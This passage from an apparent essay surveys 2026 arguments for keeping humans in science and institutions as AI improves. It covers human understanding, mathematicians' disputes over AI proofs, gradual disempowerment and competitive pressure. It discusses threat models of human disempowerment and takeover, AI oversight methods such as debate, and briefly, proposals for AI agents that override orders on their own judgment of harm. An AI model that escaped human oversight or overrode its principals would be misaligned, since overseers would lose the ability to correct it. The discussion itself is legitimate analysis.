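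But to deliver the right result, a system only needs to predict where the path ends. Suppose that in each round the user has a 5 percent chance of switching from the modern coffee shop to the neighbourhood café, and never switches back. The best guess about the exact round of the switch is right only 5 percent of the time, but the chance that the user prefers the café after 100 rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. In the appendix's version, the user's final preference is also unpredictable, at roughly even odds, but only because the user keeps switching back and forth and never settles. Even then, the system would need to ask the user only once, at the end. Fourati and colleagues acknowledge that the model shows only that some paths are unpredictable. They add that some people may keep exploring indefinitely, in which case there is no final target to predict.

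In their better reply, they assume the system has perfect foresight. It correctly predicts that the user would come to prefer the café, and produces one immediately. The user may still reject it, because they have not made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. On this view, prediction cannot replace the process of making those comparisons, because that process leads the person to want the result.

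That seems right about whether the user will accept the image today, but it is less clear that the user is needed for the result. Someone might reject a kitchen design, live with it for a year anyway, and be glad of it. If all that matters is how well the kitchen suits them in the end, a perfect predictor could go ahead without their agreement. We would probably object because people should choose their own kitchens or be able to refuse one, which are reasons of valued participation and control. Fourati and colleagues could answer that someone who had no part in the choice might never come to like the kitchen. Participation would then affect the result, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

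The system might also convince the user to want the café by explaining why they should. Fourati and colleagues reply that the explanation would then be forming the target, and that the joint process has merely been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange". This keeps the theory consistent, but it implies that a customer whom a salesperson talks into a kitchen in five minutes has also taken part in forming the target. They distinguish influence from manipulation, which steers people while undermining their ability to notice, question or redirect the steering. They also warn of *target collapse*, in which a system's limited suggestions lead different users to want similar things. The risk seems real, since Bisht and colleagues obtained such similar hypotheses from different models.

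### How much participation, and in which tasks

The argument requires less human participation than its conclusion might suggest. Fourati and colleagues say that a target can emerge even when the person only accepts or rejects what the system proposes. They also expect people to hand over routine work once the target is stable. Someone could spend an afternoon on kitchen designs and leave the drawings, orders and schedule to AI agents, and this would fit the theory. People need to stay involved only if the target keeps changing during the work, as it might for a novelist. The developers' repeated revisions to their criteria suggest that one look is often too few, but a few well-timed choices may be enough for many projects.

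The argument does not apply to questions whose answers do not depend on anyone's response. Fourati and colleagues exclude tasks with a settled target, such as transcribing speech or converting units. The same reasoning excludes whether a conjecture is true, because mathematicians' reactions to a proof do not affect its validity. The argument therefore gives no reason to keep people in the loop for the kind of work where the transitional view has its best evidence. It may still apply to choosing a conjecture, or to what makes a proof illuminating, since mathematicians may learn what they want from an explanation by reading several that leave them dissatisfied.

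Empirical science is harder to classify. Fourati and colleagues describe a scientist who studies an unfamiliar biological mechanism with an AI system and, after seeing the anomalies and hypotheses it raises, turns to a different mechanism. Some of that change may be ordinary learning. If the evidence shows that the other mechanism produces the effect, an AI system could change direction by itself, much as an agent in Anthropic's enzyme search followed up an unexpected row of repeats. In another of their examples, a machine-learning researcher decides that a benchmark is too easy and sets out to design a better one. A system with the broader aim of advancing the field might do the same. The scientist's response matters where the evidence leaves the choice open, for instance between a mechanism that would explain more of the biology and one that would lead to a drug sooner.

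## The case for human-led science even when AI does it better

The argument from emerging goals does not apply to questions such as whether a conjecture is true. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, give a reason for keeping people in science that covers such questions too. They assume AI does the main work of science better than people, with fewer mistakes, less bias and greater efficiency, and argue that people should lead research anyway. They take no position on whether such an AI would share human values.

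Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus or a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture. They agree that people should use the answers. But nobody could say why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. Somebody would also still have to decide what to ask it.

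### What the oracle leaves out

People can acquire knowledge by trusting what someone else tells them. A patient who trusts a doctor can know that a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing how. Understanding, as Heidari and Mohseni use the word, requires a person to grasp for themselves why something is so. Philosophers disagree about whether the aim of science is knowledge or understanding. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses as knowledge accumulates. Finnur Dellsén, whom Heidari and Mohseni follow, holds that it progresses as scientists become able to explain or predict more of the world correctly.

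AI has already produced a good deal of knowledge without much understanding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, but it does not explain the physics of folding or the path a protein takes to its final shape, as Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist*. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares such results to a chess engine's moves, which grandmasters trust because the engine wins, even when they cannot explain them.

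Heidari and Mohseni want science to sustain what they call durable, collective human understanding, a shared grasp of how and why the world works that people pass on. It has three parts. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limits. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge a claim and, if necessary, reject it. *Capability retention* is the community's continued ability to do the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. For the vaccine, scientists would need to be able to explain how it produces immunity, dispute a claim that it is safe in pregnancy, and develop the next one without the oracle. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to erode the second and third abilities most readily, because people can often still follow an explanation after they have lost the skill to find its faults.

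"Collective" means that no single researcher needs to understand everything. But if each member of a group assumes that somebody else understands the vaccine, the group may not understand it, so Heidari and Mohseni require that the understanding actually exist among the members. "Durable" means that each generation acquires the ability afresh. Jeannot describes how this could fail without anyone intending it. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may sensibly buy computing time and admit fewer students. Output rises at first, but eventually few people know enough to evaluate or correct the AI.

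### Three reasons to keep it

Heidari and Mohseni give three rationales for this aim. The *intrinsic* rationale is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. The *instrumental* rationale is that people who understand a system can anticipate and correct its failures. An AI that has been accurate so far may fail in a new domain or pursue aims that people do not share, and a check that relies entirely on the same AI might not reveal either problem. The third rationale is *collective self-determination*. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they need to understand something before they can contest it.

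Under the intrinsic rationale, human participation is valued for its own sake rather than needed for results, since a cure works equally well whether or not anybody understands it, whereas under the instrumental rationale, people are needed for control. Self-determination is mostly an intrinsic reason, because people may want to govern themselves even if a wise ruler would have chosen the same policies. It overlaps with control because self-government requires the power to refuse.

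Heidari and Mohseni also say that if someone found a verifiable way to align AI with human aims, the instrumental rationale would carry less weight, but the other two would be unaffected. Their case therefore rests only partly on doubts about AI.

### Which tasks to hand over

They use this aim to derive a two-part test for delegating a research task. The first part, *human understanding*, allows researchers to delegate a task only if scientists as a community can still understand the results themselves, defend or dispute them, and maintain the skills needed to do so. The second part, *human direction*, requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what findings mean. The intrinsic and instrumental rationales support the first part, and self-determination supports the second.

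Public institutions and the communities that research affects set its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The two groups share some decisions, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would do serious harm.

AI may propose any number of questions and hypotheses, but a named researcher should choose among them, give reasons for the choice and have real authority to reject the AI's recommendations. Heidari and Mohseni base this rule only on the principle of human direction. They mention evidence that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study, but don't rely on it because better systems might deliberately vary their suggestions. If thousands of drug candidates are waiting for tests, which to test first depends partly on which patients people most want to help.

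How much data analysis researchers can delegate depends on where the understanding comes from. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, it comes mainly from the synthesis, so software can search for papers and screen them. In ethnography, researchers learn through their relationship with the people they study, so an AI in their place would be doing different research. In either case, people should make the final judgment on what the results mean. Heidari and Mohseni advise them to interpret the results themselves before asking for the AI's interpretation, even if it is correct, because seeing it first skips the work that builds understanding. Junior researchers should do the analysis without AI until they are competent.

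Heidari and Mohseni would let AI check the statistics, code and references of a paper submitted for peer review. But they think a human reviewer whose name the editor knows should evaluate the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. They see review as partly a test of whether other people can understand the work, which an AI reviewer's approval would not show. They would also let AI replicate published results, since they think replication confirms a result without adding to anyone's understanding of it. Human reviewers are already scarce, so Heidari and Mohseni accept that journals would have to limit how many papers each author may submit.

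Many such rules cannot be enforced directly. Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely mostly on whether somebody can defend the work without AI, in an examination, a talk or a reply to reviewers.

Their own paper shows how much AI assistance this permits. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. But according to the paper's disclosure, Claude suggested wording for the definition of understanding and the two-part test, identified four of the main objections, and used Heidari's points to draft the section on whether AI could join the scientific community. The paper passes the test if its authors can defend all of this unaided, but readers have to trust that they can until someone questions them in person.

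### Verified and understood findings

Even researchers who follow these rules may fall behind systems that produce results faster than people can study them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore distinguish two kinds of finding. A *verified* finding has passed a check that the community accepts, such as replication or formal verification. An *understood* finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. The machine-checked proofs among OpenAI's October manuscripts are verified, but a mathematician may follow every line of one without learning why the theorem holds.

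They propose four rules for the gap between the two:

- Authors who report an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Authors whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands should disclose this, so that such findings do not spread through the literature looking understood.
- Funders should pay for the work of understanding verified findings, and universities should give credit for it.
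- This work should begin with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that affect what people decide to pursue.

The labels are easier to check than a declaration of how much AI the authors used, because a colleague can expose a false claim to understand a result by asking questions about it. Hardly anyone can check an account of who did what in private.

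Heidari and Mohseni suggest that a field could treat the size of the gap as one indicator of its dependence on AI, but the gap can widen even as people understand more. Suppose a field verifies 100 findings a year and comes to understand 80 of them. AI then raises the number of verified findings to 1,000, while better teaching and explanation raise the number that people understand to 200. The share that people understand falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, but they understand more new findings each year. By Dellsén's standard, the field is progressing faster. It is also more exposed, because it now adds 800 findings a year that nobody can defend, up from 20, and other work may come to depend on them.

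### Lives lost to slower science

If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would lead to more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni first reply that their rules govern only what scientists may record as understood, so society could still use treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and the same is still true of lithium. Patients could receive a drug that AI discovered as soon as clinical trials showed that it worked, while research into its mechanism continued.

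This answers the objection only for treatments that already exist, whereas much of the delay would come earlier, while researchers are still looking for one. Under the framework, researchers interpret results themselves, adopt a method only once they understand it, and leave some of the work to junior colleagues who are learning to do it without AI. Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year, and AI alone would take two years to find a treatment that prevents half of these deaths, while a human-led team would take three. The extra year would mean 25,000 more deaths. The history of anaesthesia doesn't address this kind of delay, because nobody delayed its discovery in order to understand it.

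The delay may often be much shorter than a year, because a few weeks of human interpretation add little when laboratory work and trials take up most of a project. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) doubts that autonomous systems speed up urgent research much, because people have to pick out the valuable results from a large amount of poor output. Hosseini would prefer "AI in the loop", where machines check the work of human scientists. But this reply depends on the faults of current AI, and Heidari and Mohseni assume an AI without those faults.

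Their second reply is that people who use what nobody understands give up the ability to foresee the consequences and correct them. They add that, in the extreme, humanity's survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. These replies can be weighed directly against the deaths from delay. In the example, suppose that a treatment nobody understands might have a hidden flaw that would kill 500,000 people, and that the extra year of human work would certainly reveal it. On average, the delay then prevents more deaths than it causes if the chance of such a flaw is above 5 percent. At 1 percent, it causes five times as many deaths as it prevents.

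This calculation uses only the instrumental rationale, which weakens as AI becomes more reliable and people find independent ways to check it. The other two rationales are harder to weigh against 25,000 deaths. Few patients would accept a later cure so that scientists could enjoy understanding it. Self-determination does not clearly favour understanding either, since a self-governing public might vote for the faster cure.

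Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies do not remove the cost, because money spent on understanding a result that already works cannot be spent on finding new ones. They also accept that under extreme urgency AI may carry out both the investigation and the interpretation. This urgent-need track has four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the affected communities and institutions or their legitimate representatives must approve it democratically, researchers must disclose it, and the results must have priority for later study. People still decide the goals and uses throughout.

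The difficulty is deciding what counts as exceptional. Cancer kills millions of people every year. If that is enough, much of medical research qualifies and the exception becomes the normal case. Otherwise, following the framework means accepting some of those deaths for the sake of understanding, and its proponents would have to defend that to patients. A democratic decision also takes time, and the people a faster cure would save may not know there is anything to vote on.

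### Trust, membership and values

Another objection is that scientists have always relied on experts whose work they do not understand, so relying on AI is nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a biologist trusts a statistician, somebody understands the statistics, and the biologist can question that person and hold them responsible. If no human understands an AI's result, there is nobody to ask. This answer is weaker against an AI that explains its results well, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. The biologist could question such an AI much as they would question the statistician, and the remaining difference would be that the statistician has a reputation to lose.

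An AI that explains and criticises scientific claims might seem to belong to the scientific community, which would make its understanding part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out membership, because communities decide whom to admit and have changed their minds before. But they argue that the AI's understanding still wouldn't be enough, because a society can explain and contest claims about its world only if people hold the understanding. This partly assumes that the understanding has to be human, which is what a sceptic would doubt. The argument is more persuasive as a point about power, since people who understood nothing would be in no position to object if the AI were wrong.

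A perfect AI might also know human values better than scientists do. Researchers and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, and an AI that combined everybody's preferences would be unlikely to represent those people any worse. Heidari and Mohseni compare letting such an AI choose the questions to replacing an election with a prediction. Even if the prediction were certain to be right, it would not give the winner authority, which comes from citizens deliberating and choosing. They would welcome an AI that proposes research agendas, as long as people set the standards for judging its proposals and can openly reject them.

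The analogy is strongest where something like an election takes place. Heidari and Mohseni admit that the way research questions are chosen is far from that, and they see this as a reason to involve more people. Until more people are involved, leaving the choice to humans mostly means leaving it to the specialists who make it now.

The last objection is that scientists lose understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists stopped doing such tasks, toolmakers and other specialists usually kept the understanding, and people still judged the results. But AI can take over the whole cycle, including the criticism that would expose its errors. They cite the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved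 it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program. An AI-written proof may have no strategy that anybody understands.

### The dispute among mathematicians

Some months earlier, mathematicians had taken up the same questions in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which sets out norms for using AI in research. The declaration followed a conference in Leiden and eight months of drafting. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It describes proof as a source of both certainty that a conclusion is true and understanding of why, and warns that automation could permanently destroy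 some of the field's broader understanding. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI tools produce, which would narrow the gap between what has been verified and what people understand.

The Leiden Declaration holds that both credit and responsibility for a published result belong to people, and that human authors alone are responsible for its correctness, however much of it a machine produced. But being responsible for a result does not obviously mean deserving credit for it. A mathematician who has checked a machine's proof can vouch for it, but it would be odd to credit that person with the discovery. The declaration's answer is that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. This is a stronger reason to credit the many people whose work the model learned from than to credit whoever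 typed the prompt.

In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes another supporter, Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Scholze concludes from the same goal that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. He works on mathematical ideas without AI because he believes they need nurturing over years, as children do.

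The dispute sharpened in September, when OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later, on September 11, Tao (2026) published a statement by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They write that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". It used to be a good proxy because a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the ideas until, ideally, students could learn them from a textbook.

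OpenAI's 166-page paper illustrates the complaint. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that it contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares such a solution to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. The 25 also complain of announcements too rushed to cite earlier work properly. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) describes such a dispute over Navier–Stokes itself. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on related equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach after word of it spread. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

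More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. Tao's support was notable because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

The medallists argue first that understanding is the purpose of mathematics, which would remain true however good AI became. Their second, separate argument is a prediction that mass-producing answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. People would then be needed to produce results, but this argument would fail if AI learned to pose fruitful questions and develop the ideas itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asks why AI should become excellent at proving theorems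 but remain poor at understanding them.

Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the letter's ranking of aims. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while for others solving problems is the goal and understanding is the means. Gowers does not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong.

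Gowers nevertheless gives a good example of what people gain by taking part. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which all differ by 6. For any power n, taking differences n times gives the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). Gowers never found a proof of the theorem, but when teachers later introduced the topic of differences, Gowers understood it much better for having discovered it first.

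Gowers did not know that Leonhard Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier, and Euler's proof did not spoil the exercise for him. AI-written proofs need not spoil such exercises for others either, although it may be harder to persuade a university to pay adults to work on questions a machine has already answered.

### Truth and benefits, whoever produces them

The opposing view is that science exists to find truths and produce benefits, and that it does not matter who finds them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply also appears in Proofs and Prompts, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". If mathematical truths are worth discovering whether or not people can understand them, mathematicians should welcome a machine that finds and confirms more. They already build on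 theorems they do not fully understand, so verified machine proofs would add to their tools. Nguyen points out that finding one's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, but that anyone can now do it by satellite without expertise, and nobody regrets the convenience.

Others see mathematicians' distress as a familiar side effect of progress. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* compares them to the human calculators whom employers valued before machines could do arithmetic. The article in Hindustan Times, first published in the Economist, says it is hard to argue that the extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off. Doğan, who shares the medallists' view that understanding matters most, adds that universities and journals spent decades rewarding the number of papers, so they can hardly blame machines for producing them efficiently.

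The satellite navigation example supports this view less than it seems to. Most users can't explain the system, but engineers can, and they can repair it when it fails. Heidari and Mohseni don't object to this kind of ignorance. They fear a system that nobody could explain, and Nguyen's example does not show that people would be content with one. The point about extra knowledge doesn't answer their argument either, since they agree that people should use verified results. They disagree with Nguyen about how much time and money people should spend on understanding those results.

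Someone can believe that science is about truth and still want people to remain part of it. Jimenez and colleagues describe the purpose of science as a disciplined search for truth about nature, and they want AI to take over much of the routine exploration. They still want human scientists to decide which possibilities matter and to take responsibility for the direction of research.

How much the two views differ in practice depends on the field. In pure mathematics, a machine can check the proof, and people are rarely harmed if understanding takes another ten years. There is therefore little need to keep people in the work for control or to remove them for speed, so the choice depends mainly on how much people value understanding. In medicine, delay kills people, but so can an error that nobody can explain. It would be consistent to agree with the medallists about mathematics and still want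 AI to lead the search for a cancer drug.

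## The case that collective projects serve people only while people run them

*Keep humans in the loop* (Shovelain and Mckernon, 2023) argues that companies, governments and other joint projects avoid some harmful races because the people in them care about one another and can object. It calls any such system a "loop", including a supermarket or an army. If the argument is right, people could be needed for control even in jobs that AI does better. This worry about how institutions would behave with fewer people in them is separate from the case for human-led science, which is mostly about what people would stop understanding if AI took over.

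Shovelain and Mckernon give taxes on large companies as one example of a harmful race. A country that cuts its rate attracts businesses from its neighbours, which then cut theirs, until every country collects less than it wanted to. American cities competed in a similar way for Amazon's second headquarters. In such a coordination failure, each country or city acts sensibly given what the others do, yet all would prefer a different result. Shovelain and Mckernon ask why these failures don't happen all the time, and part of their answer is that people hinder them.

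### What people hold back

Shovelain and Mckernon list eight kinds of role. An imaginary paint factory shows what the people in each might prevent.

| Role | What people do in it | What they might prevent at a paint factory |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Decide what the output is worth | Sales of a paint that gives off harmful fumes |
| Suppliers | Decide what the inputs cost | Cheap use of a pigment that poisons the people who mine it |
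| Workers | Carry out the work, and object if it could harm them or others | Dumping solvent in the river |
| Managers | Keep the work running well and safely, and respond to objections | Leaving a reported leak unrepaired |
| Owners and voters | Receive the benefits | Running the factory, or the council that licenses it, for nobody's benefit |
| Designers and founders | Set the system up to be safe and good for people | Building a production line without ventilation |
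| Regulators and nonprofits | Make the system bear the costs it imposes on others | Pollution that costs the owners nothing |
| Family and friends | Care for and protect one another | A worker staying in a job that makes them ill |

Shovelain and Mckernon argue that ordinary empathy, together with some influence over the system, prevents the worst outcomes, even if people are not selfless. This restraint should therefore weaken when machines replace people, or when people stop caring about those they affect. An army of robots does not depend on soldiers' willingness to fight, and the public hears less about a war in which none of its own soldiers die. Shovelain and Mckernon's examples of weakened empathy include the propaganda that precedes genocides and the cruelty of people online who would behave better in person.

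The essay relies on examples rather than measurements, and several of the roles would work without empathy. A customer who won't buy toxic paint may be thinking only of their own lungs. The argument therefore combines two kinds of restraint, concern for others and self-protection. Developers might design an AI system to consider other people, but it has no health of its own to protect.

### The network version

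Shovelain and Mckernon also describe the argument in terms of a network, in which each person is a point and a line joins any two people who deal with each other. A *cut vertex* is a person whose removal splits the network into separate parts. A *leaf* is a person with only one line.

Suppose a coordinator works with everyone in two teams of four. Teammates all work with one another, but the teams have no direct contact. If AI replaces the coordinator, the remaining eight people form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). Of these, 12 are pairs of teammates, 6 in each team, who can still reach each other directly. The other 16 pairs have one person from each team, and they can reach each other only through the AI. If AI replaces a team member instead, eight people again remain, but all 28 pairs can reach each other without the AI because the coordinator still links the teams.

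If one team's schedule forces another to work through the night, a human coordinator hears from both teams and may feel bad about it. Once the coordinator's job is automated, perhaps no person knows both teams' accounts.

Their advice is to automate leaves first and cut vertices last. Solitary work such as data entry or machine maintenance is the safest to hand over, because automating it removes little contact between people. They consider remote-controlled military drones preferable to fully autonomous ones, even for someone who dislikes both. They are most cautious about AI development, because automation there leads to more automation elsewhere. One method they recommend for AI development is debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue over a question and a person judges the winner, though they do not think such methods are sufficient.

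When an organisation automates a cut vertex, Shovelain and Mckernon recommend connecting the people on either side of it. Shops with self-service tills, for instance, usually still let customers call a member of staff. In the example, if one member of one team regularly meets one member of the other, all 28 pairs can reach each other again. This arrangement is weaker than the original because both of those members are now cut vertices, and nine of the 16 cross-team pairs have two people between them instead of one. But it costs much less than employing a full-time coordinator, so the network argument does not show that the coordinator's job has to be done by a person.

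The count also measures only whether a chain of people exists, not whether anyone in it cares or has the power to change anything. An AI coordinator that passed on every complaint would count the same as one that passed on none.

### Labour, taxes and consent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) reached a similar conclusion but relied much less on empathy. Shovelain and Mckernon mention the writer A.J. Jacobs, who tried to thank everyone behind a morning coffee and ended up thanking more than a thousand people. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, point out that these people mostly act out of self-interest. The drinker gets the coffee because they have money, and most people have money because somebody will pay for their work.

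Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions on their side explicitly, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without people's work and cooperation. They suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

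A government needs taxes, so it has a reason to educate its citizens and help them prosper. Even a dictatorship needs soldiers, police and officials, who come from the population they control and can refuse orders. A government also needs most people to obey the law willingly, since it cannot coerce everybody all the time.

AI could weaken each of these. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft and explain the laws. Companies and officials could bring this about by following their ordinary incentives, even if no AI system sought power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people stay comfortable but lose influence. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic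 needs, which could end in human extinction.

A remedy in one area can also worsen another. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state at the same time as it stops needing them.

The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and attributes what it calls the abject poverty of most of their citizens to governments that have no incentive to look after them. It recommends taxing AI before other governments lose that incentive too. But Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on their citizens. They look more like the milder version, in which people live comfortably but have little say. Norway has remained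 a democracy despite having plenty of oil money, although it was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its workers.

### Who would lose power

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, replies that people would lose their wages but some would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax that income at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Competition does not require AI systems to keep their profits either, since an owner can let a system run a business without supervision and still collect the profits.

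Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power, rather than everybody losing it. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to negotiate with one another. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

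Even if this is correct, most people would still lose their influence. Someone who owns no shares might be as powerless under a handful of owners as under machines. The owners may not keep their power for long either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them.

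*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says people will be protected politically because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They may well keep the legal right to do so, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep responding to voters they no longer needed for anything else.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their account all make matters worse, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People also act on what they expect to happen. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could cause serious social conflict before AI can replace most people.

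Jedlička seems right about the timing, since people can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance, as tobacco companies did by influencing governments and public attitudes for decades. Many countries did eventually restrict tobacco, which partly supports Jedlička, but only after millions of people had died.

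### Cruel people and considerate machines

The hardest test of Shovelain and Mckernon's argument is the record of institutions run by people. People ran the slave trade and carried out genocides, and many of them were presumably kind to their own families. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have done terrible things, but reply that these institutions still depended on people, who kept some influence over them, and that they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Yet slavery in the Americas lasted more than three centuries. Having people in an institution may limit the harm it does, but it does not ensure that the institution treats anyone decently.

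In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes human control as one of the things that prevented a nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can allow for this kind of disobedience. Perhaps nobody should build a weapon that is too dangerous to allow for it.

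The number of people involved also matters. Suppose carrying out a criminal order takes 300 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If machines do most of the work and only three people remain, the chance falls to about 3 percent. In practice refusals are not independent, because people tend to do what their colleagues do, and a commander can often replace someone who refuses. This is partly why governments have found enough people to commit atrocities. Still, someone who refuses may warn the victims or tell a journalist, and with only three people involved, far fewer could do so.

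An AI system might also be more considerate than the person it replaces. Davidson calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes AI agents that would recognise when an order could lead to harm and step in to prevent it, although it acknowledges that "harm" has no clear definition in current systems. Shovelain and Mckernon reply that machines do not replicate human empathy. This fairly describes a self-service till, but a machine may not need feelings to refuse a cruel order.

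Relying on this has two problems. First, three hundred copies of the same model are likely to make the same judgement, so they may all refuse or all obey, and the advantage of asking many different people is lost. Second, somebody decides what the model will refuse to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI officials partly because, unlike human officials, they would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. A government that plans to crush protests has little reason to buy police robots that would refuse. Considerate AI could therefore protect people from their government only if someone outside the government had a say in how the AI behaved.

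Australia's automated system for recovering welfare debts shows how automation can remove a restraint. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), debt notices were presumed correct and poor people had to prove otherwise, until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. The paper suggests that an office run by hand would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner, which is plausible, though nobody can check it. But people designed the scheme and kept it going, and a better automated system could have checked each debt before sending a notice.

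### Whether a project that keeps people can compete

Even if people make an institution more humane, it may lose to one that does without them. In his December 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman expected AI-run companies to operate much faster than those run by people, which would create strong incentives to hand over decisions even if AI did what its developers intended. Amdahl's law supports this expectation, because the steps left to people would limit how much AI could speed up the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues add that strict human oversight could make companies uncompetitive and that states face similar pressure from their rivals.

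How serious this is depends on whether keeping people sets a company back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two companies start at the same size. If human oversight makes one of them 5 percent smaller and both then grow at the same rate, its share of their combined business falls from 50 to 48.7 percent and stays there. If oversight instead reduces its yearly growth from 20 to 15 percent, its share falls to 30 percent after 20 years and to 11 percent after 50.

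Requiring a person to approve every decision probably slows a company's growth, at least once AI makes most decisions in seconds. Letting shareholders replace the system that runs the company might barely slow it. Competition is therefore a greater threat to people in the loop than to people in command, who decide whether to use a system at all. But people in command may struggle to use their power well if they no longer understand what the company does.

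A regulator could remove the disadvantage within one country by requiring the same oversight of every company. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but regard them mostly as stopgaps, because companies would have a reason to evade them. Countries without the rules might also grow faster, and the most powerful economies could then be the ones where people have the least influence. Davidson is more optimistic about agreements between countries, because few states lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its promises. Agreement would be harder if many states and companies could build equally capable systems.

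### Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text

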